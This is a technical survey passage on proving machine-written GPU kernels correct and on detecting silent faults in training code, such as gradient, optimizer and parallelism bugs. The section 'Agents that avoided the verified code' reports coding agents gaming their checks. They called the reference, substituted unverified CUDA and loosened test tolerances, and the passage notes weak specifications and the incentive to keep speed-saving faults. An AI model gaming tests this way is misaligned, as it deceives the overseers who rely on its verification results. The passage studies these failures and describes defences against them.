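Dirigo, a tool by Biberstein and colleagues, uses a solver to check whether the candidate and the reference agree on a fixed element of the output for all inputs. An ordinary test instead compares all the outputs for one input.

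Fixing the output element makes the problem much smaller. In a matrix product, the element in row 0 and column 0 depends on only one row and one column of the inputs, and all the index calculations become constants. To find the formula for that element, Dirigo records the PyTorch calls and kernel launches of both programs and works backwards from the chosen output. It analyses one thread with a symbolic thread number and splits the analysis in two whenever the code treats some threads differently. This avoids simulating every thread separately, which would be infeasible for a kernel with two million threads.

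The method relies on what Biberstein and colleagues call the output-space hypothesis. The same few lines of code usually compute every output, so a fault that only a very unusual input triggers may still affect almost every position. For example, any output of the kernel that summed only half a column can be wrong.

Dirigo gave these verdicts on the 6,988 kernels that had passed KernelBench's check:

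| Verdict | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Faulty | 600 |
| At least five outputs proved correct, no fault found | 3,341 |
| Ran out of time | 1,175 |
| Uses features that Dirigo doesn't support | 1,872 |

Of the 600 faulty kernels, 226 (3.2 percent of the collection) produce clearly wrong output for at least one input. Dirigo found these inputs and confirmed the errors on the real programs. The other 374 break CUDA's rules, for example through a race or a read outside an array. These kernels may return the right numbers on today's hardware, but they aren't guaranteed to on the next GPU.

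In all but 13 of the 226 kernels with wrong outputs, the fault appeared at every position Biberstein and colleagues sampled. This supports the hypothesis, although the sample is biased towards it, because a search that tries a few positions is more likely to find faults that appear everywhere. Dirigo tries the first and last threads of the first and last blocks early, because faults limited to a few positions are most likely there. After trying 1,289 positions, this search found a fault that affected about one output in a thousand. Checking the same kernel's outputs in order had not found the fault after 9,083 positions.

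Dirigo reported 97 percent of the faults within two minutes. Proving a kernel correct takes longer because the solver has to check every output. Biberstein and colleagues did this for 1,646 kernels. They estimate that 58 percent of the kernels without a known fault would take less than an hour each, using 40 threads, but that the slowest would take seven years.

### Writing the kernel and its proof together

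Martínez and Sorensen had language models write their solutions to KernelBench in Kuiper, a framework built on the programming language F★. A Kuiper kernel contains its own specification, and a verifier checks the code against it before Kuiper translates the code to CUDA. For the textbook matrix multiplication, the kernel has to include statements like these:

- Before it starts, each thread owns one cell of C and may only read A and B.
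- When it finishes, that cell holds the dot product of the matching row of A and column of B.
- After l steps of the loop, the accumulator holds the sum of the first l products.

The third statement is a loop invariant. The verifier checks that it holds at the start and that each iteration preserves it, which proves the second statement without running the loop. Ownership rules out races because no thread can write to a cell that another thread owns. The programmer also has to prove that the cells of all the threads together make up C, and this proof would fail for a launch that leaves 476 cells without a thread.

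The models worked in two phases. In the first, they wrote the kernel, translated it to CUDA and ran KernelBench's tests. They could postpone proofs by writing `admit()`, which makes the verifier accept a claim without checking it, but they had to remove every `admit()` before moving on. In the second phase, they wrote the full specification and its proof, and revised the code until the verifier accepted it. This order saves effort, because a failed test wastes much less work than a failed proof. The verifier's error messages are also more useful than a wrong number, because they identify the exact claim it couldn't prove.

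Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did most of the writing, while a human planned the larger components and reviewed the results. They produced kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks, and every kernel also passes KernelBench's own check. Martínez and Sorensen report that 14 of the specifications require the exact floating-point result, as for ReLU or the maximum of a row. The other 86 require only an approximation. (Their appendix marks 22 as exact. Eight of those 22 are activation functions such as sigmoid and GELU, which use exponentials or similar functions, so the count of 14 probably leaves them out.)

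Reusable parts made the work manageable. The kernel for mean squared error applies a verified function to each pair of numbers, passes the results to a verified summation, and divides by the length. After that kernel was finished, three other losses took about 60 lines each. But building the reusable parts took most of the effort, and the resulting kernels are not yet as fast as hand-tuned CUDA.

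### Agents that avoided the verified code

Early on, the agents repeatedly found ways to satisfy the task without a verified kernel. Martínez and Sorensen describe Python wrappers that called the PyTorch reference, hand-written CUDA code that ran in place of the verified kernel, and custom test scripts with tolerances loose enough for the code to pass.

They responded with written bans and required every solution to use KernelBench's original evaluation function. A text search looked for `admit()` and similar commands, and for some of the work a second agent searched the solutions for anything suspicious. A human still reviewed each solution. The small pieces of C++ that connect the verified kernels to PyTorch have no proof, so the reviewer had to make sure this code does no real computation.

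The proofs also have a few gaps. Martínez and Sorensen still assume some technical lemmas about which parts of the GPU can access a given resource, because proving them by hand would be tedious.

### Adding proofs to existing languages

ProofWright, by Chatterjee and colleagues, leaves the kernel in CUDA. Language models annotate the kernel, and the VerCors verifier uses the annotations to check the code. According to Martínez and Sorensen, ProofWright proved memory safety and the absence of races for 74 percent of the Level 1 kernels, but equivalence to the intended function for only 14 percent. *LARK* adds that the equivalence proofs cover only kernels that process each element separately, with one output per thread. This includes ReLU but not matrix multiplication.

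LARK verifies harder kernels written in CUDA, PTX or AMD's HIP, using the proof assistant Lean 4. Its developers first described in Lean how a GPU executes each instruction, and tested these descriptions against real GPUs. For each new kernel, a fixed program translates the code into this model. The proof then has three parts:

1. Lean checks that no two threads can interfere with each other between barriers.
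2. A language model divides the long list of instructions into loops and segments, and proves that this version behaves the same as the original.
3. The model proves that the segments together compute the PyTorch function.

Because Lean checks every step, a model's mistake leads to a failed proof instead of a false theorem about the kernel.

In *LARK*, the model GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 single-operation kernels correct in PTX, 10 in HIP and 9 in CUDA. Two smaller models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, proved only the three elementwise kernels. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels, including FlashAttention. The failures occurred because the proofs were too long for the models' budgets, not because the kernels were faulty.

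The researchers also planted 42 single faults in verified kernels for ReLU, softmax and matrix multiplication, and LARK rejected all of them. It had accepted the unchanged kernels, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

Finally, they tried ten kernels from widely used projects and proved nine. The tenth, a softmax kernel from llm.c, reads a cell that another thread may be writing, then discards the value. Its output is therefore right, and comparing outputs could not reveal the race. The nine proofs apply to adapted versions of the kernels, most of which change the meaning slightly, for example by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

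### Equal over the real numbers

Nearly all these proofs treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. Without this simplification, a checker would reject almost every optimised kernel, because reordering a sum changes its rounding. But the simplification also hides numerical faults.

Volta, for example, ignores conversions between number formats. A kernel that adds up ones in an fp16 accumulator never gets past 2,048, yet Volta would treat it as equivalent to a kernel with an fp32 accumulator. The softmax comparison that Driscoll and colleagues use to introduce Volta has the same problem. Only one of the two kernels subtracts the maximum. With an input of 100, the other overflows in fp32 and returns NaN, but the two are equal over the real numbers.

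The simplification can also hide what a kernel is meant to do. In fp32, (x + 12,582,912) − 12,582,912 rounds a moderately sized x to the nearest whole number, because neighbouring fp32 numbers near 12,582,912 are 1 apart. Some programmers use this for quantisation. Over the real numbers the expression equals x, so a proof would show that the rounding kernel is equivalent to one that returns x unchanged.

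In Kuiper's approximate specifications, r ≈ s means that the floating-point number r comes from a calculation whose real-number result would be s. The relation sets no limit on the difference between r and s. For example, the left-to-right sum and the Kahan sum that Martínez and Sorensen tried on the matrix-vector task both satisfy the same specification, but only the Kahan sum passes KernelBench's check.

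*LARK* states that its proof does not cover rounding or overflow. It leaves these to a test on a GPU and reports the test's tolerance next to the theorem. A proof of this kind therefore replaces the search for wrong indices, missing terms and races, but not the numerical comparison.

### Why static roundoff tools have not closed the gap

Other tools calculate in advance how much rounding error a formula can have. The user gives a range for each input, and the tool returns a bound that holds for every input in those ranges. The run-time bounds described earlier apply only to the inputs tested.

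FPTaylor represents each rounding as a factor 1 + e, where |e| is at most the unit roundoff u. For ab + c with two roundings, the computed value is

(ab(1 + e₁) + c)(1 + e₂) ≈ ab + c + ab·e₁ + (ab + c)·e₂

If a, b and c lie between 0 and 1, then ab is at most 1 and ab + c is at most 2, so the error is at most 3u (about 0.0015 in fp16) plus a tiny remainder that FPTaylor bounds separately. For larger formulas, FPTaylor uses an optimiser to find the worst inputs.

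Daisy instead tracks the range and error of each intermediate value through the program. Simple ranges can be too wide. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, they give x − x a range from −1 to 1, even though it is always 0. Daisy can also use affine arithmetic, which tracks quantities that vary together. Satire simplifies large formulas piece by piece and can handle more than 100,000 operations.

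One output of a 4,096-term matrix product takes 8,191 operations, so size is no longer the obstacle for such a kernel, though each output of KernelBench's softmax task still depends on nearly 800,000 operations. The bigger problem is that a bound that holds for every input has to cover very unlikely ones. Suppose the 4,096 pairs of numbers lie between −1 and 1. In the worst case, every product is 1, the running total grows to 4,096, and the rounding errors of an fp32 accumulator can add up to about 0.5. If the numbers are random, the result is typically around 20 and the error around 0.00002. Driscoll and colleagues also object that contrived inputs make worst-case bounds too large to give useful insight.

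Such a bound could still reveal the problem with the fp16 accumulator. The same calculation gives an error bound of about 4,096 for it, as large as the largest possible result, so the user would at least learn that an accurate answer isn't guaranteed.

Applying roundoff tools to whole kernels raises three more problems. The error bound depends on the range of every activation in the network, which users rarely know. The tools normally assume that the hardware rounds each operation as IEEE 754 requires, but tensor cores don't. They also analyse formulas or ordinary sequential code, so using them on a kernel means first extracting its formula from thousands of threads, with every rounding in the right place. Volta's symbolic execution could supply the order of the operations, but it drops the number formats, which a roundoff tool needs most.

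### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A kernel proved to match its specification can still be wrong if the specification is wrong or incomplete. For example, a model might specify softmax only as a function whose outputs are positive and sum to 1 in each row. A kernel that ignores its input and returns 1/N everywhere, where N is the row length, satisfies that specification. In equivalence checking, the reference serves as the specification, so the check misses any mistake that the reference and the candidate share, as differential testing does.

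Specifications can also leave cases out. The real numbers don't include NaN, so the two versions of ReLU that differ only on NaN are equal over the reals. LARK's theorems don't cover NaN inputs either.

Martínez and Sorensen found that agents sometimes write a specification that is too weak, though not often when their instructions require full verification. They argue that a person can review specifications because they are short and many kernels can share them. They also suggest generating several specifications independently and comparing them. In *LARK*, the task fixes the theorem before the kernel arrives, so the agent that writes the proof cannot choose it. A language model writes the Lean version of the PyTorch function, and the developers can only test the assumption that the two match.

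### Compilers, hardware and other assumptions

The systems also differ in how much of the kernel their proofs cover:

| System | Compares the kernel with | Outputs covered | Shapes per proof | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volta | Another GPU kernel | First block | One | Real |
| Dirigo | PyTorch code | Selected ones, or all | One | Real |
| Kuiper | A written specification | All | Many | Exact floating-point for 14 tasks, ≈ for 86 |
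| LARK | A Lean version of PyTorch code | All | One | Real |

A proof for one shape is enough if the program never uses another. Biberstein and colleagues point out that PyTorch's and JAX's compilers also specialise code for fixed shapes. But a kernel proved correct for rows of 1,024 numbers may still have a wrong mask for rows of 1,000. Kuiper's proofs can leave the size, memory layout and element type unspecified, so one proof covers a family of kernels.

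All the proofs also rely on software and hardware that nobody has verified. NVIDIA's tools translate PTX into the machine code that the GPU runs, and a mistake in that translation could invalidate any proof about the PTX. Kuiper also depends on F★, the solver behind it and the translation to CUDA. The compiler bugs described earlier show that such faults occur. Martínez and Sorensen reply that all kernels share these components, so checking them once benefits every kernel, whereas each benchmark task needs its own reference and tolerance. That is a good reason to prefer proofs, but the final compiled kernel still needs to be tested on the hardware.

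The model of the GPU can also be incomplete. *LARK* models memory as unbounded, so its theorem doesn't rule out a kernel that returns the right result but also writes past the end of a tensor. Its integers are unbounded too, so an index that overflows 32 bits on the GPU would be correct in the model. Dirigo gives integers their true widths and can represent such an overflow.

Many of the fastest kernels also cannot yet be proved correct. LARK rejects kernels that use atomic additions, bf16, 8-bit formats, or the asynchronous copies and matrix instructions of recent NVIDIA GPUs. Its matrix product is 64 × 256 by 256 × 512, far smaller than those in Volta's tests.

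### What a proof costs

Volta needs no language model and takes a few minutes of computing time per kernel. LARK's proofs are much more expensive. Counting failed attempts, GLM 5.3 used 466 million input tokens, which cost $73, for each single-operation kernel it proved in PTX or CUDA. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $39 per proof, but *LARK* shows that it proved only elementwise kernels. Better models may lower the cost. Opus 5.5 used only 107 million input tokens per fused kernel, even though those kernels are harder.

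At these prices, proving every candidate is impractical for a system that generates thousands. Testing first and proving only the kernels that someone intends to use costs far less, and Kuiper's two phases follow this order. An equivalence checker such as Dirigo is useful between testing and proof, because it can reject many faulty kernels within minutes even when a full proof would take hours.

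## Checking training code: gradients, optimizers and whole runs

Training can go wrong even when a kernel returns the right output. Each training step runs the model forward to compute the loss, then works backwards to compute the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. The GPUs combine their gradients, and an optimizer uses the result to update the weights. A mistake in any stage after the forward pass doesn't change that step's loss.

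Such a mistake also repeats at every step. Over 10,000 steps, equal-sized errors with the same sign add up to about 100 times as much as those with random signs.

### Testing a gradient with finite differences

The backward pass often has its own kernel, with its own formula. A tester can check it by changing one input x slightly in both directions and measuring how the output changes:

f′(x) ≈ (f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

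The true derivative of f(x) = x³ at x = 1 is 3. A central difference with h = 0.1 gives (1.331 − 0.729)/0.2 = 3.01, and h = 0.01 gives 3.0001. The truncation error is about h²·f‴(x)/6, so dividing h by 10 divides the error by about 100.

Rounding limits how small h can be. Each value of f has a rounding error of up to u|f|, and after division by 2h the two errors can contribute u|f|/h. The total error, h²|f‴|/6 + u|f|/h, is smallest at h = (3u|f|/|f‴|)^(1/3), which is close to u^(1/3) if f and its third derivative are of similar size. In fp64, where u is 2⁻⁵³, the best step is then about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

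Suppose the loss is 10 and the gradient of one weight is 0.001:

| Format | Step, u^(1/3) | Change in the loss, 2h × 0.001 | Gap between numbers near 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 0.0000048 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| fp32 | 0.0039 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| bf16 | 0.16 | 0.0003 | 0.0625 |

In bf16 the two losses nearly always round to the same number, so the check returns 0. In fp32, rounding each loss just once can shift the result by 12 percent, and a real loss involves many roundings. The tester therefore writes the formula in fp64, checks its gradient with finite differences, and uses that gradient as the reference for the low-precision backward kernel. Shah and Shrestha compared their hand-written backward pass for a family of recurrent models with fp64 results, and the two agreed to within 3.3 × 10⁻³.

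Their verifier also has a gradient gate, but the machine-written kernels in their audit had no backward pass for it to test. The high failure rates they found therefore apply only to forward computation.

A gradient check compares the backward pass only with its own forward pass. If a GELU kernel omits the factor of 0.5 and its gradient is doubled to match, the check still passes.

### Kinks, dropout and large tensors

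Finite-difference checks also reject some correct gradients. ReLU has a kink at 0, where the central-difference formula gives 0.5 and PyTorch returns 0. The formula is also wrong close to the kink. At x = h/2, where h is the step size, it gives 0.75, but the true derivative is 1. In a tensor of a million standard normal numbers, about four lie within 5 × 10⁻⁶ of zero, so the tester should leave such elements out.

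Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, causes much larger errors. If the two calls draw different random numbers and their losses differ by 0.01, dividing the difference by 2h gives a "gradient" of about 1,000. Resetting the random seed before each call fixes this.

The check is also slow, because it needs two forward passes per weight. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 33.6 million passes, or more than nine hours at a millisecond each. A random directional derivative needs only two. The tester draws a vector v of standard normal numbers, one per weight, and compares

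(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv)) / 2h with g · v

where g is the gradient from the backward pass. If g is wrong by a vector e, the two sides differ by e · v, which has a standard deviation equal to the length of e. The difference comes out below a hundredth of that length less than 1 percent of the time, so one direction is usually enough.

The directional check is weaker when only a few elements are wrong. If the matrix's gradient elements are all similar in size and one is missing, the mismatch is typically about 0.02 percent of the gradient's length. An fp64 check can detect a mismatch that small, but a bf16 comparison can't. Restricting v to one layer at a time makes the check more sensitive and helps locate the fault.

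### Averaging micro-batches of different lengths

When a batch doesn't fit in memory, the training code splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before the optimizer runs. Language models normally train on the mean loss over all the tokens in the batch that they should learn to predict. If the code instead averages within each micro-batch and then averages those means, tokens in short micro-batches get too much weight.

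Take a model with one weight, w. Micro-batch A has 100 tokens, each with a loss of (w − 1)², and micro-batch B has 900 tokens, each with a loss of w². The two versions minimise

- correct: 0.1(w − 1)² + 0.9w², with gradient 2w − 0.2
- faulty: 0.5(w − 1)² + 0.5w², with gradient 2w − 1

In the faulty version, each token in A counts five times as much as it should.

| w | Correct gradient | Faulty gradient | Mean loss per token |
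|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.09 |

Starting from w = 2 with small steps, w approaches 0.5 in the faulty run and the loss falls from 3.70 to 0.25. The correct run reaches a loss of 0.09. The faulty gradient has the wrong sign between w = 0.1 and w = 0.5, but nobody can tell this from the falling loss.

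Every kernel in this example can be correct, and each micro-batch's loss is correct on its own. To find the fault, the tester computes the gradient once for the whole batch and once in micro-batches with unequal token counts. The counts must differ because the two gradients agree despite the fault when every micro-batch has 500 tokens. The tester also has to know the intended objective, since some recipes deliberately weight every conversation equally.

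Similar loss scaling bugs have occurred in Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's widely used framework for training on many GPUs. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists two, both of which produced wrong gradients. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) mentions that developers and users needed months of discussion to pinpoint a loss scaling bug in the framework.

### Updates lost to rounding

Even when the gradient is correct, the optimizer can fail to change the weights. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training code. In one run the system examined, the AdamW optimizer updated bf16 weights directly with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The loss looked normal, but 92 percent of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value.

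The spacing of bf16 numbers explains this. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, so it moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. The bf16 numbers next to 0.02 are 0.00012 away, and a move of 0.000005 rounds back to 0.02. Only weights below about 0.002 can move at all. If the weights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, 92 percent are larger than that. (The exact match is partly luck, because real steps vary in size.)

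AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a decay setting of 0.1, this multiplies the weight by 0.9999995, a change so small that rounding to bf16 always erases it. Over 100,000 steps, this effect alone should have shrunk the weights by 5 percent. Training code usually avoids both problems by keeping an fp32 copy of the weights for the optimizer.

Small gradients, such as 10⁻⁸, round to 0 in fp16. To prevent this, the training code multiplies the loss by a large number such as 65,536, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor, and divides the gradients by that number before the update. If the code also clips gradients, meaning that it shrinks them when their overall length exceeds a limit, it should divide before clipping. Suppose the limit is 1 and the true length is 0.5, so clipping should do nothing. If the code clips first, it cuts the scaled length from 32,768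 to 1, and dividing then leaves a length of 1/65,536 instead of 0.5. AdamW's own rescaling makes up for most of the lost size, so the loss can keep falling despite the error.

Low precision can also make a run fail visibly. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2022 training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model. The loss exploded repeatedly in fp16, and the developers reduced the problem by switching to bf16 and clipping gradients.

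### GPUs that disagree

The switch to bf16 exposed BLOOM to a different bug. Large models use tensor parallelism, which splits a layer's weights across GPUs, but every GPU keeps a full copy of small layers such as LayerNorm. These copies should remain identical. The bf16 optimizer in DeepSpeed, the training library, clipped the gradients of these layers only on the first GPU. If clipping should have cut a gradient to a tenth of its size, the first GPU used the reduced gradient and the others used the full one.

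The copies diverged for ten days before anyone noticed, in a run that used 384 A100 GPUs for three and a half months. The loss looked normal because each GPU kept using its own copy. When Jiang, Zhou and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model and merged the copies, the validation loss was 1.1 percent higher after 2,000 steps and 3.1 percent higher after 4,000. The bug was in code for low-precision training, but rounding did not cause it.

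GPUs can also add up a gradient too many times when they communicate. They combine gradients with an all-reduce, which adds the values from every GPU and gives each GPU the total. If eight GPUs already hold the total g and perform another all-reduce, each ends up with 8g. Wen and colleagues found this error in the gradients of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's query-normalisation weights. As with the clipping mistake, AdamW hides most of the effect of multiplying a gradient by a constant.

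### Comparing one step with a trusted run

TTrace, the system by Jiang, Fu and colleagues, compares a distributed program with a single-GPU version of a smaller model. Its procedure is:

1. It gives both programs the same weights and data. It derives each random seed from the tensor's name, so that both programs generate the same values however the GPUs divide them.
2. It runs one training step and records the inputs and outputs of each layer, the gradients, and the weights after the update.
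3. It joins the pieces from different GPUs into full tensors, and reports any copies that should agree but don't.
4. It compares each tensor with its counterpart by dividing the norm of the difference by the norm of the reference.
5. If an early error has spread to later layers, it replaces every layer's input with the same fresh values in both programs and compares again. Only the faulty layer should then differ.

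To set the thresholds, TTrace runs the single-GPU program again with random changes to its input, each about the size of one rounding error. The differences between the two runs show how much ordinary rounding errors grow from layer to layer. In the examples Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted, the bugs caused errors of around 100 times the machine epsilon of bf16, while correct distributed runs stayed within a small multiple of it.

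TTrace detected 11 known bugs in Megatron-LM and a related NVIDIA library, and three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. One of the known bugs selected the wrong entries when GPUs shared the embedding table. The loss took more than 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, to differ by 3 percent from that of a correct run, while TTrace found the bug in 54 seconds. The error was large in the first few layers but shrank as it passed through correct layers, so the loss was a poor way to detect it.

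As with kernel outputs, the comparison misses a mistake that both programs share, and a norm over a whole tensor can hide an error in a few elements.

Plumbline uses code from the model's official release, usually its Hugging Face implementation, as a somewhat independent reference. It runs the first few layers of the real model through this reference in fp32 on a CPU. For each group of weights, such as attention, Plumbline computes the relative gradient error and divides it by the noise level. The noise level is either the difference between repeated runs or the difference between the reference in bf16 and in fp32, whichever is larger. A ratio above 4 counts as a failure.

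A run can fail only if its ratio is above 4. In runs without known defects the ratio reached 3.44, which leaves little room before a false alarm. Wen and colleagues also report that the failed runs with a known defect had ratios of at least 4.35. This is little evidence about missed faults, because defective runs with ratios of 4 or below could not have failed.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

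TrainCheck, by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, checks a training run without needing a second run of the same model. It records runs of correct example programs and infers invariants, which are rules that held throughout those runs, and the conditions under which each rule applies. The rule relevant to BLOOM's fault is that any weight tensor not split across GPUs must be identical on all of them. Another rule is that the optimizer must change the weights.

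TrainCheck stores a hash of each tensor, a short code that changes if any value in the tensor does. The copies should match exactly, so the comparison needs no tolerance, and even a difference of 10⁻⁸ in one value triggers an alert. In a reproduction of the BLOOM bug, clipping began in the second step and TrainCheck reported the mismatch in the third.

TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced training errors within one step of the trigger. Detectors that used the loss, accuracy and gradient size found two, both in models that had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck missed a fault in saving checkpoints and a wrong step count that made a run stop too early. It also helped find six previously unknown bugs. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report few false alarms on 63 tutorial programs without known bugs.

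Equality rules miss errors that are identical on every GPU. For example, if every GPU weights the micro-batches wrongly in the same way, all copies of the parameters still match and the optimizer still changes them. TrainCheck would need another rule to detect this error, whereas recomputing the gradient would reveal it directly.

### Proving the parallel plan

TrainVerify proves that dividing a model among GPUs doesn't change what it computes. It compares the graph of operations for the model on a single imaginary device with the graph for the distributed version. Both graphs cover a full training step, including the backward pass and the optimizer.

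For example, two GPUs can compute x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ by each calculating one term, then using an all-reduce to add them. A proof using symbols instead of numbers shows that the distributed result equals the original. Without the all-reduce, the first GPU has only x₁w₁, and the proof fails.

Real models have too many values for this, so TrainVerify splits the graph into stages that a solver can check in parallel. It also shrinks the tensors while preserving how they divide among the GPUs, and Lu and colleagues prove that the result also holds for the full-size tensors. Verifying a plan for Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters on 8,192 GPUs took 8 hours, and verifying one for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters on 2,048 GPUs took 9 hours. TrainVerify rejected all 14 faulty plans that Lu and colleagues recreated from real bugs, each within a minute on a smaller setup.

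Like most of the kernel proofs, these treat numbers as exact, so they would accept the bf16 optimizer that loses its updates. They also assume that the single-device model is right and that the kernels and communication library do what the graph specifies. TrainVerify can't read ordinary Megatron-LM code directly, because it needs a graph and a record of which pieces belong to which tensor.

Another tool, Scalify, checked Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters in 2 minutes and 37 seconds, according to *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025). The test used inference graphs, which have no backward pass or optimizer, so the time isn't comparable with TrainVerify's 8 hours. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a method for checking whether two frameworks' different implementations of the same model are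 equivalent. The method finds the rewriting rules it needs during the proof.

### When training and inference disagree

In reinforcement learning, small differences between the program that generates text and the one that trains on it can add up, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token's log probability is off by 0.01 with a random sign, the probability of a 1,000-token text is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. If all the errors have the same sign, the factor is about 22,000.

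A tester can measure this before training starts by loading the same weights into both programs and comparing the log-probabilities of the same tokens.

Larger disagreements come from ordinary mistakes. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe a bug in Hugging Face's library that left dropout on during evaluation in several models' flash-attention code, so the results changed from run to run. Wen and colleagues found that two frameworks left out a table of weights when they exported Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Plumbline tests the export by training for one step with a learning rate of 0. The weights shouldn't change, so the exported file must match the original bit for bit.

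### Is the loss curve evidence?

Teams do rely on loss curves. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes a model for advertising tasks, reports that its training code produced a stable, steadily falling loss, and that checkpoints came within one percentage point of a reference implementation on three public benchmarks. The developers concluded that their parallel layout, checkpoint conversion and optimizer had no hidden faults. Matching benchmark scores are good evidence that the forward pass and conversion are correct, but both results are weak evidence that the optimizer is.

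Plumbline's results show that a falling loss is weak evidence that training code is correct. It found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, and 32 of them were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the system's convergence checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably. If one training setup in five has a silent fault, and half of the faulty setups and all of the correct ones pass such a check, then passing lowers the chance of a fault only from 20 to 11 percent.

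Looking at the value of the loss helps more. In one of these runs, the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b had transposed a weight matrix in each of its 32 experts. The matrices were square, so no shape error occurred. The loss still fell, but it started at 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing uniformly among 200,000 tokens would give a loss of 12.2, so comparing the first value with the expected one would have revealed the problem.

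Checking the first loss value can't detect a fault that occurs later in the training step. *ATTUNE* (2026), which describes an automated system for speeding up training, tested a gate that checks the settings and the first loss value. The gate passed all 460 legitimate runs and caught all 29 faulty settings and five large errors in the forward pass, but it missed the nine remaining faults. One of them skipped the step that combines gradients, which leaves the first loss unchanged. Another shifted the selection of training tokens by one place, which changed the loss by 2.0 percent, about as much as the largest legitimate change.

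A full curve that matches a trusted run is stronger evidence, if the tester knows how much correct runs differ. One resumed run failed to restore the optimizer's step count, and its loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 percent. The fault was clear because repeated correct runs differed by at most 0.02 percent. It could have passed with a tolerance of a few percent, which Jiang, Fu and colleagues describe as common practice. Their example with the 4,000-step delay would have passed any short comparison at that tolerance.

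### Training code written by agents

Nearly all the faults above come from shared frameworks and libraries, and the studies don't attribute them to language models. BLOOM's optimizer bug dates from 2022, before agents wrote such code. Plumbline does use a coding agent, but to choose and run the checks. The rules for passing are fixed, and a human confirms each problem. There is therefore still little data on how often machine-written training code contains these faults.

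*ForgeTrain* (2026) describes an agent that writes an entire training framework without human help. Its code first has to match a trusted run bit for bit at chosen points. Once it does, the agent may reorder calculations for speed, and the code then only has to match the trusted run in training quality. The bitwise comparison can expose a wrong gradient or update immediately if the chosen points include it. The later comparison has to allow for rounding, so a fault the agent introduces at that stage is harder to detect.

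An agent trying to speed up training also has a reason to keep some of these faults. For example, skipping the step that combines gradients across GPUs saves communication time and leaves the first loss value unchanged. ATTUNE's agent changes only settings, so it can't easily make this mistake, but an agent that edits the training code could. Comparing the weights on different GPUs after one update would reveal the error.
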